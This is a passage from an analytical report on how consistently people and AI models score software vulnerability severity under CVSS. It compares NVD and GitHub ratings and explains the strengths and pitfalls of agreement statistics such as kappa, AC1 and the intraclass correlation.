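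The NVD publishes a log of each comparison. In *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for GitHub, Inc. as of 06/27/2026* (2026), GitHub, which assigns CVEs for many open-source projects, matched the NVD on 264 of 320 metric values, or 82.5%. But each flaw has eight metrics and one mismatch is enough to make the vectors differ, so only 5 of the 40 flaws had identical vectors. The severity levels calculated from the vectors match for 22 of the first 39 flaws in the log, or 56%. For CVE-2026-48776, GitHub's vector gives a score of 4.2 (Medium) and the NVD's gives 9.1 (Critical).

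The first entry, CVE-2025-58175, shows how much one metric can change the score. GitHub set Attack Complexity to High, which gives 6.5 (Medium), and the NVD analyst set it to Low, which gives 8.2 (High). They agreed on the other seven metrics: the attack comes over a network, needs no account and no help from a user, and stays within one security authority, with High harm to confidentiality, none to integrity and Low harm to availability. The analyst's stated reason for choosing Low was that the public material showed no race condition (an attack that depends on precise timing), no secret specific to each installation and no need to intercept someone else's traffic. GitHub may have known of an obstacle that the public material left out, or it may have counted a difficulty that CVSS does not recognise.

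The same reason appears for 19 of the 56 mismatches in the log, and in all 19 GitHub rated the severity High and the analyst rated it Low. Random errors would go in both directions, so the two organisations probably apply different rules.

| Who is compared | What has to match | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Two participants (Wunder and colleagues) | Severity level | 41% |
| Participant and published score (Wunder and colleagues) | Severity level | 55% |
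| Same participant, nine months apart (Wunder and colleagues) | Severity level | 57% |
| Participant and NVD (Holm and Afridi) | Severity level, version 2 | 62% |
| Two committee members (Mell and colleagues) | Order of two vectors | 77.5% |
| GitHub and NVD, June 2026 | One metric value | 82.5% |
| GitHub and NVD, June 2026 | Severity level | 56% |
| GitHub and NVD, June 2026 | Whole vector | 12.5% |

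Agreement figures differ mostly because studies count different things as a match. Claude's 88% agreement with security firms is for severity levels, so the comparable figures are those from 41% to 62%, all much lower. Claude's figure may be higher because the firms had clearer cases or better information, or because they saw Claude's rating first. An evaluator could find out by having two firms rate the same findings without seeing Claude's rating or each other's.

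### Different scores for the same description

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *The Flaw Within*, looked for disagreement within the NVD. They used language-processing software to group 124,034 entries by the meaning of their descriptions, then extracted details that affect severity, such as whether the attacker needs an account. They counted a group as inconsistent if its entries shared those details but had different scores. They found 12,866 entries in such groups, about 10% of the total.

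The software may have created some of these groups by putting different flaws together. It was right about 79% of the time on a sample of 1,000 entries that the researchers had sorted by hand. Groups with word-for-word identical descriptions avoid this problem, and 528 of those 2,234 groups (24%) had inconsistent scores.

When flaws with identical descriptions have different scores, that does not prove any of the scores wrong. Three flaws in HPE Data Protector, a backup product, have the same one-sentence description but scores of 5.5, 7.5 and 9.8. The researchers read the original reports and found that the flaws were different and all three scores were right. Someone had apparently copied the first description into the other two entries. A model given only the description cannot score all three correctly.

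Privileges Required caused the most inconsistency in the NVD. Scope caused little, which is surprising given the survey's 60–40 splits on it. NVD analysts may share a convention for scoring Scope that outside scorers do not know, which would partly explain their consistency.

### Unclear rules, missing facts and carelessness

An evaluator who finds two experts disagreeing needs to know why, because the remedy depends on the cause.

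Scope is the clearest example of a rule that people cannot apply. The documentation has guidance and examples for it, but participants in Wunder and colleagues' study called the metric confusing, and one who had studied the guidance said they had never fully understood it. Other rules are clear enough, but many scorers don't know them. FIRST tells scorers to rate the reasonable worst case, but only 65 of 196 participants said they usually do, while 121 said they rate a realistic scenario. About 30% had never read the documentation, which is spread across three documents.

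The rules are also unclear for weaknesses that do no harm by themselves, such as a server that reveals its version number. Under the specification, a flaw that causes no damage should be rated None, but 68 of 97 participants rated the version number flaw Medium. This was the highest agreement on any of the eight flaws, though Medium may be the wrong rating. One participant tried to lower the score by "arbitrarily selecting Physical attack vector", choosing the metrics to fit a verdict already reached.

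Missing facts affect other metrics more than User Interaction. Participants complained 67 times that they lacked the context to judge the three kinds of harm, but only three times that they lacked it for User Interaction. The NVD's logs show that for CVE-2026-48776, GitHub rated the harm to confidentiality and integrity Low, and the analyst changed both to High because the public information listed no limits on the damage. A maintainer could settle such a case by stating what data the attacker can reach.

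Carelessness is easiest to recognise when a record contradicts itself. For CVE-2026-49356, the NVD analyst changed User Interaction from None to Required, but the logged reason was that the attacker does not need user interaction, which supports GitHub's value of None. Zhang and colleagues found a Cisco flaw whose description mentions "persuading a user to click a crafted link", although its NVD vector lists User Interaction as None.

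Experts on the CVSS committee make mistakes too. One of the twelve in the NIST test entered every comparison backwards and so ranked some of the most dangerous vectors as the least severe. Mell and colleagues noticed because this expert disagreed with the others on 82% of pairs. The disagreement fell to 26% once they reversed the answers. Another expert finished in 43 minutes and offered to repeat the task more carefully. The second attempt took 48 minutes, and the expert gave different answers for 27.9% of the pairs. An evaluator with only one expert would have had no comparison to reveal either problem.

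Pooling several ratings reduces errors from carelessness, because different people are unlikely to make the same slip. In the NIST test, the experts' combined opinion generally moved closer to the official scores as the researchers added more experts. Pooling doesn't help when most people misread a rule or lack the same fact. In the survey, a majority vote would have set Scope to Unchanged for both cross-site scripting flaws, contrary to FIRST's guidance.

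In the nine-month follow-up, the participants read the same descriptions as before, so missing facts alone cannot explain why their answers changed. They may have been careless, learned something in between, or had no firm rule and decided differently each time.

When a model and an expert disagree because of carelessness, the error can be the expert's. If the cause is a missing fact, the evaluator should check whether the model and the expert had the same information. If the rule is unclear, both answers may be defensible, and marking one wrong measures only whether the model interprets the rule as that expert does.

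### Fewer second opinions since April 2026

The NVD's cutback also means that researchers can no longer count on having both a CNA's score and an NVD analyst's score for the same flaw. Under the process NVD updated on April 14, its staff may still add their own score if they notice that an existing one lacks support or if a user asks for one. NIST also moved backlogged CVEs published in the NVD before March 1, 2026 to a "Not Scheduled" category, so many older flaws may never get an NVD score.

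The remaining pairs are less representative, because staff now have more reason to look at scores that seem doubtful. GitHub's logs fit this explanation. GitHub matched on 84.4% of metric values in NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for GitHub, Inc. as of 03/26/2026* (2026), which predates the change, close to June's 82.5%. But GitHub had set Attack Complexity to High for only 6 of the 40 flaws in the March log, compared with 25 of 40 in June. High is the less common value and lowers the score, so by June staff may have been choosing flaws that they suspected GitHub had scored too low. However, each log covers just 40 flaws, and the mix of new flaws may have changed for other reasons.

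The answer key for any test that spans April 2026 now changes scorers partway through without showing it. A model that perfectly reproduced the NVD analysts' vectors would match GitHub's severity level on only 56% of the June flaws. If an evaluator used NVD scores for older flaws and GitHub's for newer ones, that model would seem to have got much worse.

The NVD has also weakened its check on CNAs. According to its website, it has suspended reductions in acceptance levels until further notice, so a CNA can keep a high level even if its scores come to differ from the analysts'. Some entries do not describe real flaws. Constantin (2026), in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*, reports that the security company JFrog examined 55 CVEs from one GitHub repository and found that AI had invented 54 of them. The invented CVEs still reached the NVD, one with a score of 10. NIST is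 now seeking public advice on how to modernise the database for AI-powered vulnerability research, according to Poireault (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*.

### Newer rating systems

In principle, CVSS 4.0 removes two of the disputes in the survey. It replaces Scope with separate metrics for harm to the vulnerable system and to other systems. It also divides Required user interaction into Passive and Active, so a scorer can record that the victim only had to open a page. Scorers may find the new distinctions easier, but there are now eleven base metrics instead of eight, which gives them more chances to disagree.

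NVD also compares CNAs' scores with its analysts' scores on version 4.0, so some agreement data exist for that version. The published thresholds need correcting before anyone relies on them, because they are based on 320 comparisons, but 40 flaws with eleven metrics each make 440. Each comparison also involves only two organisations, so the data cannot show how widely a large group of scorers would differ on one flaw, as the 2020–21 survey did for version 3.1.

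Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) replaces the score with a decision tree that ends in an action, such as repairing a flaw immediately or waiting for the next scheduled update. *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response* (Spring et al., 2020) reports agreement figures from a small pilot in which SSVC's designers rated nine vulnerabilities themselves. The designers are likely to agree on how to use the tree more often than ordinary users would.

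These figures can't substitute for measuring agreement on the scales proposed in 2026 for rating jailbreaks, which are inputs that get an AI model to ignore its safety rules. Jailbreak raters judge different things, such as how much a harmful answer would help someone. Each scale needs its own test, in which several people rate the same jailbreaks independently.

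## Which statistic should report agreement, and what does each one hide?

In November 2026, Claude's severity ratings matched the security firms' ratings on 88.0% of 1,868 findings. The same results can also be reported as agreement of 0.73, 0.78 or 0.85, on scales where 1 is perfect. All of these figures are correct, but they are calculated with different allowances for chance agreement and different amounts of credit for near misses.

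### One formula with several versions of chance

Percent agreement, written p_o, is the number of matches divided by the number of items. Raters can score well on it without judging the items. In an example from the teaching notes *Measurement in Health and Disease*, one observer answers "No" for 80 of 100 cases and another answers "No" for all of them. They agree on 80% of the cases, although the second observer's answers contain no information about them.

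Most other statistics subtract the agreement that chance would produce. Klein (2018), in *Implementing a general framework for assessing interrater agreement in Stata*, writes them in a single form:

coefficient = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_e is the agreement expected by chance. The coefficient is 1 when the raters always match, 0 when they match at the chance rate, and negative when they match less often. For the observer who always answers "No", Cohen's version of p_e is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, so the coefficient is 0.

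In the table below, a_k and b_k are the shares of items that raters A and B place in level k, m_k is the average of those shares over all raters, and q is the number of levels. The last column broadly follows *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (Geijer, Båth and Wessman, 2025).

| Statistic | Calculation | Suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | p_o = matches ÷ items | A first description of two raters |
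| Cohen's kappa | p_e = Σ a_k × b_k | Two raters, unordered categories |
| Weighted kappa | As Cohen's, with partial credit for near misses | Two raters, ordered levels |
| Fleiss' kappa | p_o = average share of rater pairs that match; p_e = Σ m_k² | Many raters, unordered categories, no missing ratings |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement) | Any number of raters, any scale, missing ratings |
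| Gwet's AC1 | p_e = Σ m_k × (1 − m_k) ÷ (q − 1) | Two or more raters, unordered categories |
| Intraclass correlation | Variance between items ÷ total variance | Numeric scores, several raters |
| Mean absolute error | Average of \|model's score − reference score\| | Numeric scores, a model against a reference |

### What 89% of 198 reports could mean

Carlini and colleagues reported that contractors gave the same severity level as Claude for 89% of 198 reports, or about 176 matches. They did not say how many reports fell into each level. Kappa depends heavily on those counts, as three invented cases show. In each case, both raters use the four levels in the same proportions. The interval for kappa uses the approximate standard error from *Measurement in Health and Disease*, √(p_o(1 − p_o) / n) ÷ (1 − p_e), where n is the number of reports.

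| Invented shares of the four levels | p_e | Cohen's kappa | 95% interval for kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 0.250 | 0.85 | 0.79 to 0.91 | 0.85 |
| 85%, 10%, 5%, 0% | 0.735 | 0.58 | 0.42 to 0.75 | 0.88 |
| 94%, 4%, 2%, 0% | 0.886 | 0.03 | −0.35 to 0.41 | 0.88 |

In the most lopsided case, 89% agreement is almost the lowest possible. Each rater places only 6% of reports outside the most common level, so the two can disagree on at most 12% of reports and must agree on at least 88%. When the four levels are equally common, the same 89% shows skill at telling them apart, but a reader who sees only that figure can't tell which case it came from.

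The November findings roughly indicate which case is closer to the truth. If the 198 reports had the same mix of levels as the November grid, kappa would be about 0.79. But Anthropic sent the most severe bugs to the contractors first, so the April mix was probably more lopsided and the true kappa was probably lower.

Even the raw rate is uncertain. With 176 matches in 198 reports, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 84% to 93% by the Wilson method, a standard calculation for proportions. A confidence interval accounts only for chance variation in random sampling, so it can't correct for the fact that these reports were not a random sample of Claude's findings.

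### High agreement with low kappa

In 1990, Feinstein and Cicchetti described cases where raters agree on nearly everything but kappa is close to zero. Statisticians call this the prevalence paradox because it occurs when one category is much more common than the others.

A simple model in *Measurement in Health and Disease* shows how kappa can fall while raw agreement stays the same. Suppose two reviewers decide separately whether each flaw is Critical, and each is right 95% of the time whether or not it is. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens for 90.5% of flaws. That rate is the same however many flaws are Critical, but kappa falls from 0.81 if half of them are to 0.45 if 5% are and 0.14 if 1% are.

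The low kappa reflects real disagreement between the reviewers. Among 1,000 flaws of which 10 are Critical, each reviewer labels about 59 as Critical, most of them by mistake, and only about 12 flaws appear on both lists. The reviewers are as skilled as before, but they give very different answers to someone who needs to know which flaws are Critical. Kappa measures how well raters distinguish the items in a particular collection, so kappas from sets with different mixes of vulnerabilities are not comparable.

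### Does AC1 solve the problem?

Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, regards the low values as a fault in kappa and proposes AC1 as the remedy. In his example, two raters sort 125 people into "+" and "−". Both choose "+" for 118 people, and they disagree on the other seven. They agree 94.4% of the time, yet Cohen's kappa is −0.02, while AC1 is 0.94.

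Gwet assumes that a rater who knows the answer gives it and a rater who doesn't picks a category at random. He therefore counts an agreement as chance only if at least one rater guessed. With two categories, a guess produces a match half the time, so chance agreement is half the probability that at least one rater guessed. Nobody can observe that probability, so Gwet estimates it as 4m(1 − m), where m is the share of ratings in one category. The estimate is 1 when raters use the two categories equally and close to 0 when almost every rating is the same. Halving this estimate gives a chance agreement of 2m(1 − m), which is the formula in the table with q = 2.

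Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa*, object that 2m(1 − m), which AC1 subtracts as chance agreement, is the rate at which two independent raters with the same rate of "positive" ratings would disagree. As one category becomes more common, two independent raters agree more often by chance, but AC1 subtracts less. In their example, each rater says "positive" for 90% of items and the raters never say "negative" about the same item. Agreement is 80%, the lowest that those totals allow. Kappa is −0.11 and AC1 is 0.76.

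Gwet also argued that AC1 is less biased than kappa. Vach and Gerke reply that Gwet measured the bias against a "true" value defined by his own model of guessing, so AC1 was bound to come closer to it than kappa. This objection is sound, though it does not show that his model of guessing is wrong for every set of raters.

The dispute is about how to interpret lopsided ratings. AC1 assumes they mean the raters were mostly certain. That may be reasonable for two doctors who see few sick patients and recognise most of them, but it is a poor assumption for a model that may rate nearly everything High by default, because AC1 would count that default as certainty. Kappa has the opposite weakness, since even careful raters can get a low kappa if nearly all the flaws in a sample really are High and they have few chances to show that they can recognise anything else.

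Kappa is the safer choice for supporting a claim that a model can tell severity levels apart. In Gwet's example, the raters used "−" seven times between them but never for the same person. The near-zero kappa correctly reflects this lack of agreement on "−", which an AC1 of 0.94 hides.

Agreement by category is clearer than either. It is twice the number of items that both raters put in a category, divided by the total number of times the two raters used that category. For Gwet's data, it is 97% for "+" and 0% for "−". For the November grid, it is 92% for High, 91% for Medium, 69% for Critical and 61% for Low.

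When categories are about equally common, the choice of coefficient hardly matters. *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, a chapter from Gwet's handbook, gives an example with 75% agreement and fairly balanced categories, where kappa is 0.51 and AC1 is 0.50.

### Near misses and "within one level"

Severity levels are ordered, so calling a Critical flaw High is a smaller mistake than calling it Low. Weighted kappa accounts for this by giving partial credit. With four levels, linear weights give a pair of ratings 1 for a match, 0.67 for one level apart, 0.33 for two and 0 for three. Quadratic weights give 1, 0.89, 0.56 and 0. The weighted p_o is the average credit the raters earned, and the weighted p_e is the average they would earn by chance. Cicchetti and Fleiss, in *Comparison of the Null Distributions of Weighted Kappa*, found by simulation that weighted kappa needs a minimum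 of 20 to 100 cases, depending on the number of levels.

Weighting often raises kappa, because most disagreements are small. In *Measurement in Health and Disease*, a general practitioner and a health visitor rate the physical health of 366 people on four levels. Kappa is 0.13 without weights, 0.23 with linear weights and 0.35 with quadratic weights. In the November grid, weighting lowers kappa.

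| Statistic for the November grid | Value |
|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 88.0% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.78 |
| Weighted kappa, linear | 0.77 |
| Weighted kappa, quadratic | 0.73 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, ignoring the order of levels | 0.78 |
| AC1 | 0.85 |
| Cohen's kappa, two groups only (High or Critical against Medium or Low) | 0.86 |

The fall is mainly due to 17 findings on which Claude and the firm were three levels apart, one choosing Critical and the other Low. Quadratic weights count each of these as nine times as bad as a one-level difference. The weights are a judgment about which errors matter, so evaluators should choose them before they see the data. An evaluator who picks them afterwards could report either 0.73 or 0.77 here, or merge the levels into two groups and report 0.86.

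Agreement "within one level" is a cruder form of partial credit, since it counts a near miss as a full match. If every rating in a sample is High or Critical, agreement within one level is 100% however badly the raters do, because those levels are adjacent. If each rater puts 95% of flaws in those two levels, at least 90% of rating pairs must still fall within one level.

In the November grid, agreement within one level barely distinguishes Claude's ratings from a constant answer. Claude was within one level of the firms on 97.9% of findings, while answering "High" every time would have scored 97.1%. The gap is wider on exact matches, where Claude scored 88.0% and answering "High" every time would have scored 65.4%. The contractors' 98% in April needs the same comparison, but nobody outside Anthropic can make it without the number of reports at each level.

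### How far apart are two answers?

Any statistic that gives partial credit depends on an assumption about how far apart the answers are. In the CVSS survey, for example, Wunder and colleagues measured agreement with Finn's coefficient, which is 1 minus the ratio of the ratings' variance to the variance that random answers would produce. Three questions split participants in roughly similar proportions but had very different coefficients.

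| Question | Main split of answers | Finn's coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| User Interaction for stored cross-site scripting | 57 Required, 40 None | 0.02 |
| Attack Vector for the Acrobat flaw | About 60% Local, 40% Network | 0.21 |
| Attack Vector for the banking app | 66 Network, 29 Adjacent | 0.75 |

Attack Vector has four values, in the order Network, Adjacent, Local and Physical. Finn's coefficient treats them as equally spaced, so the banking app's two main answers are one step apart and Acrobat's are two steps apart. Doubling the distance quadruples the variance. Since random answers on a four-step scale have a variance of 1.25, a 70–30 split gives 1 − 0.21/1.25 = 0.83 if the answers are one step apart, but 1 − 0.84/1.25 = 0.33 if they are two steps apart. User Interaction has only two values, so random answers vary much less, and a 59–41 split scores barely better than guessing.

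Wunder and colleagues point out that the spacing between categories explains the high figure for the banking app, but still describe its ratings as noticeably inconsistent. The CVSS formula supports their caution. It assigns 0.85 to Network, 0.62 to Adjacent and 0.55 to Local, which puts Adjacent almost as far from Network as Local is. If those constants are used as the distances, the coefficient for the Chrome flaw, where about 70% chose Network and 30% Local, rises from 0.33 to about 0.65, while the banking app's stays at about 0.76. The assumption of equal steps between categories therefore accounted for nearly three quarters of the gap between the two flaws' coefficients.

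### Many raters and missing ratings

For three or more raters, Fleiss' kappa averages how often each pair of raters matches, then corrects for chance. For the severity levels in the CVSS survey, it is 0.07 for one group of participants and 0.06 for the other. Pairs of participants matched 41% of the time, and chance agreement under the formula is about 36% or 37%.

All eight flaws in the survey have a published level of Medium or High, so participants had little variation to detect, and each group scored only four flaws. The same experts might get a much higher kappa on a collection that ranged from trivial to catastrophic. The survey's 0.07 therefore does not mean that professionals score vulnerabilities almost at random, and it would be unfair to compare it with Claude's 0.78.

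Confidence intervals for Fleiss' kappa are often calculated incorrectly. Gwet shows in *Large sample variance of Fleiss generalized kappa* that the usual variance formula, which SPSS and other software included, is not valid for constructing them. Researchers can instead resample the items many times and measure how much the coefficient varies.

Krippendorff's alpha accepts any number of raters and any type of scale, and it keeps every item that at least two people rated. With unordered categories and no missing ratings, it is Fleiss' kappa with a small upward adjustment that shrinks toward zero as the sample grows. For two raters and 198 reports, the adjustment changes p_o by less than 0.0003.

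Alpha can use items that lack some ratings. Klein cites evidence that this gives less biased results than discarding those items when ratings are missing completely at random, but he knew of no studies of other patterns. On Anthropic's ledger, maintainers are less likely to publish a rating for a flaw they consider trivial, so ratings are not missing completely at random, and alpha would not correct for their absence.

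### Numeric scores

Grouping CVSS scores into levels throws away detail. The intraclass correlation uses the scores themselves. In its usual form for absolute agreement, it is:

variance between flaws ÷ (variance between flaws + variance between raters + leftover variance)

Geijer and colleagues list four choices that change the answer:

- whether the same raters score every item
- whether those raters stand for a larger population
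- whether the figure describes one rater or the average of several
- whether raters must give the same scores or only rank the items consistently

Reliability can look much higher when it is reported for the average of several raters than for a single rater. If one rater's reliability is 0.40, the average of five such raters has a reliability of 5 × 0.40 / (1 + 4 × 0.40) = 0.77. A company that has one analyst score each flaw gets scores with a reliability of 0.40.

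Suppose a reviewer scores five flaws 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, and a model scores each one point higher. The ordinary correlation and the consistency version of the intraclass correlation are both 1.0, while the absolute-agreement version, which requires equal scores, is 0.83. Now suppose the reviewer's scores are 8.0, 8.2, 8.4, 8.6 and 8.8, and the model again adds one point to each. The model's error is the same size, but absolute agreement falls to 0.17 because the flaws differ so little in score, which is the numeric counterpart of the prevalence paradox.

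Mean absolute error is 1.0 point in both examples, and anyone who uses CVSS can understand it. It does not show whether the model scored too high or too low, so it should be reported with the average signed error, which is +1.0 here. It can also make a model look better than it is when the reference scores are close together. If every reference score lies between 7.0 and 8.8, a program that always answers 7.9 will never be wrong by more than 0.9. Evaluators should publish the error of the best constant answer next to the model's.

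### The same kappa for different mistakes

Suppose two models and a reviewer each rate the same 100 flaws as serious (High or Critical) or not serious. The first table shows a model that makes random errors.

| Random errors | Reviewer: serious | Reviewer: not serious |
|---|---|---|
| Model: serious | 40 | 10 |
| Model: not serious | 10 | 40 |

The next model errs only by overstating severity.

| Steady overstatement | Reviewer: serious | Reviewer: not serious |
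|---|---|---|
| Model: serious | 30 | 20 |
| Model: not serious | 0 | 50 |

Each model matches the reviewer on 80 of the 100 flaws. Expected chance agreement is 0.50 in both tables, so both models have a kappa of 0.60. Yet a security team would use them differently. With the overstating model, the team can recheck the 50 flaws on its serious list and find everything the reviewer considers serious. With the other model, the same check would miss ten serious flaws, and the team would have to go through all 100 to find them.

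Switching coefficients doesn't help distinguish random errors from consistent overstatement. AC1 is 0.60 for the random errors and 0.62 for the overstatement, and Fleiss' kappa is 0.60 and 0.58. Geijer and colleagues note that alpha and other kappa-type measures do not separate steady bias from random error. The totals show the bias, because the overstating model calls 50 flaws serious and the reviewer calls only 30.

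### Labels for kappa

Researchers often describe a coefficient with a word, usually from a scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977 as benchmarks for discussing a medical example. Landis and Koch acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary. Others use the same cut-offs with different words. For example, the teaching page *Assessing agreement using Cohen’s kappa* reproduces a version by the statistician Altman.

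| Coefficient | Landis and Koch | Altman | Wunder and colleagues, for Finn's coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 to 0.20 | Slight | Poor | Very poor |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair | Fair | Poor |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate | Moderate | Fair |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial | Good | Moderate |
| 0.81 to 1.00 | Almost perfect | Very good | Substantial |

A kappa of 0.75 is "substantial", "good" or "moderate", depending on which published scale is used. The label can also change with the coefficient. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* (2013), which Gwet co-wrote, reports a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757 for the same set of psychiatric ratings. On the Landis and Koch scale, that kappa indicates "moderate" agreement and that AC1 "substantial" agreement. Vach and Gerke argue against applying the scale to AC1, because Landis and Koch designed it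 for kappa and AC1 usually gives higher values.

The labels also don't account for sampling error. Klein describes a stricter method, due to Gwet, which assigns the highest label that the data support with at least 95% confidence. With four equally common levels, the 198 reports gave a kappa of 0.85, which is "almost perfect" on the ordinary scale. The chance that the true value is above 0.81 is only about 92%, so the stricter method lowers the label to "substantial". This method accounts for the uncertainty properly, but the boundaries between labels are just as arbitrary. Whether a kappa of 0.78 is good enough depends on what happens to the flaws that a model gets wrong.

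### What a report should publish

The most useful thing an evaluator can publish is the full cross-table, which shows how often each model rating was paired with each human rating. With four severity levels, the table has only sixteen numbers. Readers can use it to calculate any coefficient in this section, choose their own weights and see how the model did on Critical flaws. Anthropic's November grid allows this, but the April announcement gives only two percentages and a total, which is not enough. For numeric scores, the equivalent is the list of paired scores, or of paired vectors if the model produced vectors.

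The headline figure needs a confidence interval suited to the claim it supports. For the November grid, the simple formula gives an interval of 0.75 to 0.80 for kappa. This treats the 1,868 findings as independent, but one misunderstanding may affect several findings from the same project, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. The firms are also only a sample of possible raters. Klein explains that generalising to other raters requires a separate allowance for differences between them, which needs at least three raters on the same items. An evaluator with a single human rating per flaw can measure agreement with those reviewers but can't estimate how much it would change with others.

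Evaluators should report the direction of disagreement next to the headline agreement statistic. For levels, they should give the number of AI ratings above and below the human one, and for scores, the average signed error. They should also name the coefficient and its weights, explain how they treated missing ratings, and give the result that a constant answer would achieve.

Finally, the report should show how well human experts agree with each other on the same flaws, using the same statistic. This figure should not come from another study, because a different mix of severities can change kappa from 0.81 to 0.14 with no change in skill. If two firms independently rated a few hundred of the November findings and reached a kappa of 0.60 with each other, Claude's 0.78 would look suspiciously high, and the evaluator should ask whether the firms had seen Claude's ratings first. If the firms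 reached 0.90, Claude would need to agree more closely with the experts before it could replace a second firm.

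## Can a model be more accurate than the experts and agree with them less?

If experts tend to make the same mistakes, a model that avoids those mistakes can agree with each expert less often than the experts agree with each other. If they make their mistakes independently, a more accurate model will generally agree with them more. Agreement rates alone don't show whether the experts' mistakes are shared or independent, so an evaluator needs other evidence to tell what a model's agreement with them implies about its accuracy.

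### From accuracy to agreement

Suppose two raters decide whether each flaw is serious (High or Critical), and every flaw has a right answer. Rater A is right with probability a, and rater B with probability b. They agree when both are right and also when both are wrong, because a yes/no question has only one wrong answer. If their errors are independent, so that A does no worse than usual on the flaws that B gets wrong, then:

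P(agree) = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

Two experts who are each 80% accurate agree on 0.64 + 0.04 = 68% of flaws. A perfect model agrees with each of them on 80%, since it differs from an expert only where the expert is wrong. A model that copies the first expert is also 80% accurate, but it agrees with that expert on 100% of flaws and with the second on 68%.

An evaluator who used the first expert's ratings as the answer key would give the copy 100% and the perfect model 80%. The copy still scores higher when the scores are averaged over both experts, with 84% against the perfect model's 80%.

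When experts are often wrong, a model's agreement with them barely rises as the model becomes more accurate. A model that improves from 80% to 100% accuracy raises its agreement with an expert who is 80% accurate from 68% to 80%. With an expert who is 60% accurate, the same improvement raises agreement only from 56% to 60%, a difference that could easily go undetected in a sample of a few hundred flaws.

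The formula assumes that raters are equally accurate on serious and minor flaws. If they are not, an evaluator has to apply it to each kind separately and average the results. With four severity levels, two raters can both be wrong and still disagree. If mistaken raters choose each of the three wrong levels equally often, the two experts agree on about 65% of flaws instead of 68%, while the perfect model still agrees with each expert on 80%.

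*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) argues that accuracy measured against pooled human labels can serve as a lower bound on a model's true accuracy. This can work when errors are independent because, by the formula, two raters who both do better than a coin toss never agree more often than the less accurate one is right. The bound fails for the copying model because it repeats the expert's errors, so its measured accuracy is 100% while its true accuracy is 80%.

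An evaluator can draw some conclusions without assuming independence. In the November comparison, Claude and the security firms agreed on whether a flaw was at least High in 1,773 of 1,868 cases, or 94.9%. If the firms were right in 90% of cases, Claude's accuracy would be about 85% if it was wrong in every disagreement and about 95% if it was right in every one. If the firms were right in only 80% of cases, the range would be about 75% to 85%. Either way, Claude's accuracy on this question must be within about 5 percentage points of the firms' accuracy.

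Disagreement between raters also sets a minimum on their average error rate. GitHub and the NVD analysts chose different severity levels for 17 of 39 flaws in the June log. If each flaw has one correct level, at least one of them was wrong on each of those 17, so their average error rate was at least about 22%. No agreement rate can set a maximum, because raters can agree on wrong answers.

### Is human agreement a ceiling?

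A system can score higher than the level of agreement between human annotators, which language-processing researchers have often treated as the best score possible. In the example of the two experts, the perfect model matches each expert on 80% of flaws, while the experts match each other on 68%.

In *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, Boguslav and Cohen (2017) looked for the origin of the claim that a system can't score higher than the rate at which human annotators agree. With help from a professional literature search service, they found papers by prominent researchers that stated the claim, but none cited a source. They also found six papers describing 20 systems that scored above the human agreement rate, on tasks such as identifying medical terms in clinical notes and detecting deception in court. For these systems, the median agreement between annotators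 was 0.75 and the median system score was 0.84.

Some of their evidence is weaker than it looks. Across the 20 systems, higher human agreement went with higher system scores, and Boguslav and Cohen took this as a sign that the results were not flukes. But they had included only systems that scored above human agreement, so any system with a high agreement rate had to have a high score. They also compared different measures. Researchers usually report human agreement as kappa and system performance as F1, which combines the share of a system's positive answers that are right with the share of actual positives it finds. The two measures are about equal when chance agreement is close to zero, as it is for marking phrases in a long text, but not for a typical yes/no task.

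Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, supported Boguslav and Cohen with simulations that used the same measure for people and models. In the first simulation, each item has a number, and a higher number makes an annotator more likely to label the item positive. Two annotators each label half of the 1,000 training items. A simple statistical model learns from the combined labels, and then the model and both annotators label 100 new items. Over 100 runs, the model's average F1 against the annotators was 0.67, while the annotators' F1 against each other was 0.58. The corresponding kappas were about 0.35 and 0.16.

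The model scored higher because it always chose the likelier label. If annotators label an item positive 70% of the time, two of them agree 58% of the time (0.49 + 0.09), but a model that always answers "positive" agrees with each of them 70% of the time. Because the two simulated annotators follow the same rules, the result also applies to one person labelling the items twice. A model could therefore match a CVSS scorer's earlier ratings more often than scorers matched their own after nine months, which was 57% of the time.

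To make the task harder, Richie and colleagues then gave the annotators different thresholds, made them more consistent, hid from the model a factor that the annotators used, and added random noise to the model's answers. The model still matched the annotators better than they matched each other in 46 of 54 combinations of these changes. Different thresholds helped the model because it learned a compromise between a strict annotator and a lenient one, which was closer to each than they were to each other. All eight failures involved the hidden factor. A severity model has the same disadvantage if it reads only a bug report while the reviewers also know the product.

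These simulations measure how well a model matches the annotators, with no separate record of who is right. *Explainable Agreement through Simulation* (2018) warns that a system which scores better than a realistic simulated human may only be learning the noise in a dataset. It concludes that researchers had exhausted a popular dataset for detecting controversial topics and needed more labels to tell good systems apart. Richie and colleagues worry about the opposite mistake, in which researchers abandon a usable dataset and pay for a new one because models have reached the human agreement rate. Both concerns are reasonable. A model can pass the human agreement rate before a dataset is used up, but passing it does not show that the model is more accurate than people.

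In the CVSS survey, pairs of participants chose the same severity level 41% of the time. A model that gave the most common level for each of the eight flaws would have matched 432 of the 784 ratings, or 55%. No other fixed set of eight answers could match more, so the ceiling on agreement with these participants is 14 points above their agreement with each other.

To reach the highest possible agreement with the participants, a model would have to repeat their likely mistakes. Most participants gave a rating of Medium to the server that reveals its version number, although the specification implies None. If None is right, a model that corrected only this answer would match just 373 of the participants' ratings, or 48%.

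### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

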